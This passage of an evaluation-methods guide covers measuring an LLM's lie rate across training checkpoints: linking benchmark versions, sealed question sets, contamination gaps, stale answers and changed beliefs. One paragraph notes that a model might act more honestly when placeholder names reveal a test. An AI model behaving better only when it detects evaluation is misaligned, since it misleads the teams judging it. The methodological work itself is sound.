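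The weakness of this method is that changing the questions affects models differently. Haas and colleagues scored 13 models on the old and new versions of SimpleQA with the same grader. The average score fell by only 0.3 points, but individual changes ranged from −4.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to +2.9 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The changes had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, some of it from sampling noise. A correction based on the average of many outside models could therefore easily be 2 or 3 points wrong for the team's own model. Older versions of the same model are probably better anchors than unrelated ones.

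A correction may have to stretch the scores as well as shift them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compared two versions of METR's Time Horizon, which estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. Across seven systems measured on both versions, the slope between the two sets of scores on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With any one system removed, the slope ranged from 1.13 to 1.28. The paper recommends choosing anchor systems that cover the whole range of earlier scores, because systems with similar scores provide little information about the slope.

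Item response theory, which researchers developed for exams, combines all this information in one statistical model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models. In a common version, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ honestly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's honesty, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates more honest models from less honest ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, $a_j$ is the same for every question.

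If the team fits the old and new tests separately, each scale has an arbitrary zero point, so the team has to link the two scales. In the Rasch model, it can do this by adding a single constant. For example, if the anchor questions' average difficulty is 0.2 in the old fit and −0.1 in the new one, the team adds 0.3 to every difficulty and honesty value from the new fit. Models can also serve as anchors. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question, so the same models link all parts of the benchmark.

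*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes how to link versions of a test that keeps changing. A link fitted to all the anchors together only requires them to be stable as a group, so a few may drift. The method filters the anchors, gives more weight to those with more responses, and includes the uncertainty of the link in the final scores. Treating the linking constant as exact will make the reported intervals too narrow.

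Item response theory makes strong assumptions for an honesty project:

- One number describes a model's honesty. This is doubtful on a test like MASK, where evasion also lowers the lie rate.
- Enough different models have answered the questions. Five checkpoints of one model are too few and too similar for estimating the difficulty of 400 questions.
- Later models stay within the range of the earlier ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a model outside that range may leave too few anchors near its level for a precise estimate. Successful honesty training would move a model out of the range on purpose.

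A team that has kept only average scores can still put several benchmarks on one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. But splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, so the results depend on how the data are divided. For most honesty projects, keeping the checkpoints is easier and more reliable.

### Parallel sets from one pool

A team can write a large pool of questions before training starts and divide it at random into several sets. The sets are then equally hard on average, and the ordinary formula for independent samples accounts for the remaining differences. The main assumption is that the division is random. Questions written later, by other people or with a newer generating model, don't belong to the same pool.

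The method reduces precision, because the team loses the benefit of pairing when it compares round 4 on one set with round 5 on another. To measure the fall from 30% to 24% in the running example as precisely as with pairing, the team would need about 75% more questions.

Different random sets of several thousand questions can give very similar scores. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation. It sorts pages into ten levels by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough guide to how often a model has seen the material, and draws 500 pages from each level. Over three runs, scores had an average standard deviation of at most about 1 point, and the models' ranking did not change. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for a score near 50%, so generating new questions added little extra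 variation. With 400 questions, the standard deviation from chance would be 2.5 points.

### Whether fresh versions change scores and rankings

Some benchmarks regularly add new questions. *DeepFact* (2026) mentions FreshQA, which updates questions about fast-changing facts, and RealTime QA, which uses newly announced questions, for example each week. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds each private test from six months of recent research papers, using the same eight subjects and procedure. The fixed procedure makes the tests more comparable, though newer papers may still be harder.

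Other benchmarks publish half their questions and withhold the rest. FACTS Parametric, a test of factual recall, has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions, and Kaggle runs all the official evaluations. The leaderboard averages the scores on the two halves, which makes the result more precise. But inflation on the public half still raises the average by half as much, so a team checking for overfitting should report the halves separately.

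*MMLU-CF* (2024) checks for contamination by comparing models' scores on its public and private halves. Before the public half came out, 96% of the score gaps were below 1 point, so a much larger gap later would suggest that models had learned from the public questions.

Without such a baseline, the gap is hard to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. Slightly easier public tasks could explain why nearly all the gaps were positive, but they explain less well why the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof that any model memorised the tasks.

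New versions of a test have changed models' scores more than their rankings. On SimpleQA Verified, only two pairs of neighbouring models among the 13 swapped places. Much of the change in individual scores may come from how Haas and colleagues chose the questions. When they had to drop some, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version, and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower.

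An honesty team would cause a similar problem if it chose new questions that its starting model had lied on. Regression to the mean would then make the fall in lying on the new set look too large and hide some of the adaptation. Cheng and colleagues instead filtered FACTS Parametric with five open-weight models, to keep the filter separate from the commercial models they planned to evaluate.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared existing tests with newly generated ones on hallucination, safety and two other topics. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on the existing hallucination test and 92.9% on the new one, while Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 58.4% and 87.1%. The top four of the 14 models in the main comparison kept their order. Below them, Gemma 4 31B fell from 5th to joint 10th, and Grok 4 rose from 10th to joint 6th. These models were within about 2 points of each other on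 the new test, so their order means little. Even two new versions of the hallucination test put only about 87% of model pairs in the same order.

On safety, the old and new rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02, where 1 means the same order. The main reason was the mix of tests in the old score, not overfitting. That score averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of whether its output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67. An honesty score that mixes lies with refusals could also give a false sign of overfitting when a team changes its questions.

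Changing the grader mattered much less here. When Deniz and colleagues regraded the hallucination answers with a different model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.998, and the top three stayed the same. The tested models differed widely, though. A grader change that shifts one checkpoint by 1 point hardly affects such a correlation, but it could reverse the order of two neighbouring rounds.

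### Facts, templates and beliefs

The correct answer to a factual question can change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five factuality benchmarks. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the official answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark, with 37% out of date in TruthfulQA. These shares are rough, because the lookup was right only about 90% of the time.

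Outdated benchmark answers affect some models more than others. On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, 23% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were current but marked wrong, compared with 8% of Llama 3 8B's. If round 6 adds newer training data, the model may seem to state more falsehoods because its answers are more current. This problem affects MASK's lie rate less, because that rate doesn't depend on the true answer.

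Putting a date in the question keeps most answers from going out of date. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) rewrites questions such as "Who is the CEO?" to ask who held the post at a named company in a given year. For FACTS Search, which tests how well models use web search, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if three people judged its answer unlikely to change within five years.

Language models can now write factual questions cheaply. *IRB* (2026) produced 1,838 questions from Wikipedia for about $18 in 16 hours, and 94.5% of a sample of 200 were sound. Questions that tempt a model to lie are harder to generate. Ren and colleagues avoided model-written prompts for MASK because placeholder names such as "ABC Company" can reveal that the situation is a test. A model might then behave more honestly on a generated replacement set than on the original, and the team training it would mistake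 this for the result of better training.

Generated questions also tend to share a template. Bang and colleagues ask models about animals, plants and medicines that don't exist, with names made by mixing real ones. This method can produce an almost unlimited number of questions. But a model that learned to reject odd-sounding names would do well on every new set, and $A$ would be close to zero even though the model had learned only the template. Some replacement questions should therefore use new templates.

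Questions written by people can also be repetitive. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded. If a random split puts some of these in the selection set and others in a sealed set, the sealed ones are no longer fully fresh. The team should split the pool by template or source so that similar questions stay in the same set.

Training can change what a model believes as well as what it says, so grading round 5 against the starting model's beliefs would count an honest statement of a new belief as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks each question five times in a neutral setting and drops any question where the model's answer disagrees with the truth. A team that does this for every checkpoint will score each one on a slightly different set of questions, so it should also report the lie rate on the questions that all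 checkpoints share.

MASK keeps every item, but a change in beliefs can still affect the result. Suppose the starting model has a stable belief on 320 of 400 items and lies on 120 of those. After training, it has a stable belief on 280 items and lies on 105 of those. The lie rate on all items falls from 30% to 26%, but the rate among items with a stable belief stays at 37.5%. The team should report both rates.

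Measuring beliefs again also raises the cost of rescoring. At six answers per yes-or-no MASK item, scoring ten checkpoints on 400 such items would take 24,000 answers, or $240 at 1 cent per answer.

### A schedule for using up a pool

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to, recommends keeping a held-out set for later evaluations. Thresholdout and the Ladder limit how much a team learns each time it scores a model, but with a few hundred questions, opening a new sealed set at each milestone is more practical.

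Suppose a team plans 12 rounds with a milestone after every fourth. It needs one selection set and three sealed sets, and the last should be the largest because it supports the final claim. A pool of 2,000 questions could be divided like this:

| Set | Questions | When the team uses it | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 400 | Every round | 6.6 points |
| Sealed set A | 300 | After round 4 | 7.7 points |
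| Sealed set B | 300 | After round 8 | 7.7 points |
| Final sealed set | 1,000 | After round 12 | 4.2 points |

The last column is for two checkpoints, with one answer per question and the variance of the running example. Sets A and B can show that a large gain is false, but only the final set can detect a modest one. In general, a project with $M$ milestones needs

$$N = n_{\text{selection}} + (M-1)\,n_{\text{interim}} + n_{\text{final}}$$

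questions. A team with only MASK's 1,000 public items could use 400 for selection and save 600 for a single final test, which would detect a fall of about 5.4 points.

At each milestone, the team scores the starting model, the previous milestone's model and the current one on the next sealed set, and calculates $A$. If training continues, the results have influenced that decision, so the set is no longer sealed. The team can then add it to the selection set, which would grow from 400 questions to 700 after round 4 and to 1,000 after round 8. If the team still compares older checkpoints with new ones, it should score the older ones on the added questions too. If the old selection questions have clearly become unreliable through reuse, the team should replace them with the newly unsealed set instead.

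The team should write down in advance what would make it replace questions before the next milestone. Reasonable triggers are:

- The interval for $A$ lies above zero, or $A$ exceeds a limit set in advance.
- The team has scored so many candidates that, by the winner's-curse formula, luck alone could produce the gain it is looking for.
- Test questions or close paraphrases turn up in the training data.
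- The model lies on so few questions that the set can no longer show an improvement.
- Official answers have gone out of date, or the grader turns out to misread a type of question. Here the team should correct the answers or the grader and regrade the stored answers from every round.

Replacing the selection questions every round would use up 400 questions each time, and Hu and Tang saw no benefit from doing so in a small trial. If the project might run beyond 12 rounds, the team should write another 300 questions at the start, because questions written later may differ from the rest of the pool.

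The schedule works only if the team logs every scoring, including failed runs and repeats. Each entry should record the date, the checkpoint, the versions of the questions and the grader, the model settings, the raw answers, who saw the score and what they decided next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses a strict version of this for a test with 3,000 questions that models should decline to answer or treat with caution. Its software verifies which model is answering, checks the settings for each response and stores hashes of every run, which reveal any later change to the files. A small team can manage with a shared file whose entries nobody edits later. The number of entries for a question set is the number of candidates to use in the winner's-curse formula. A sealed set no longer counts as sealed once someone has read any of its entries.
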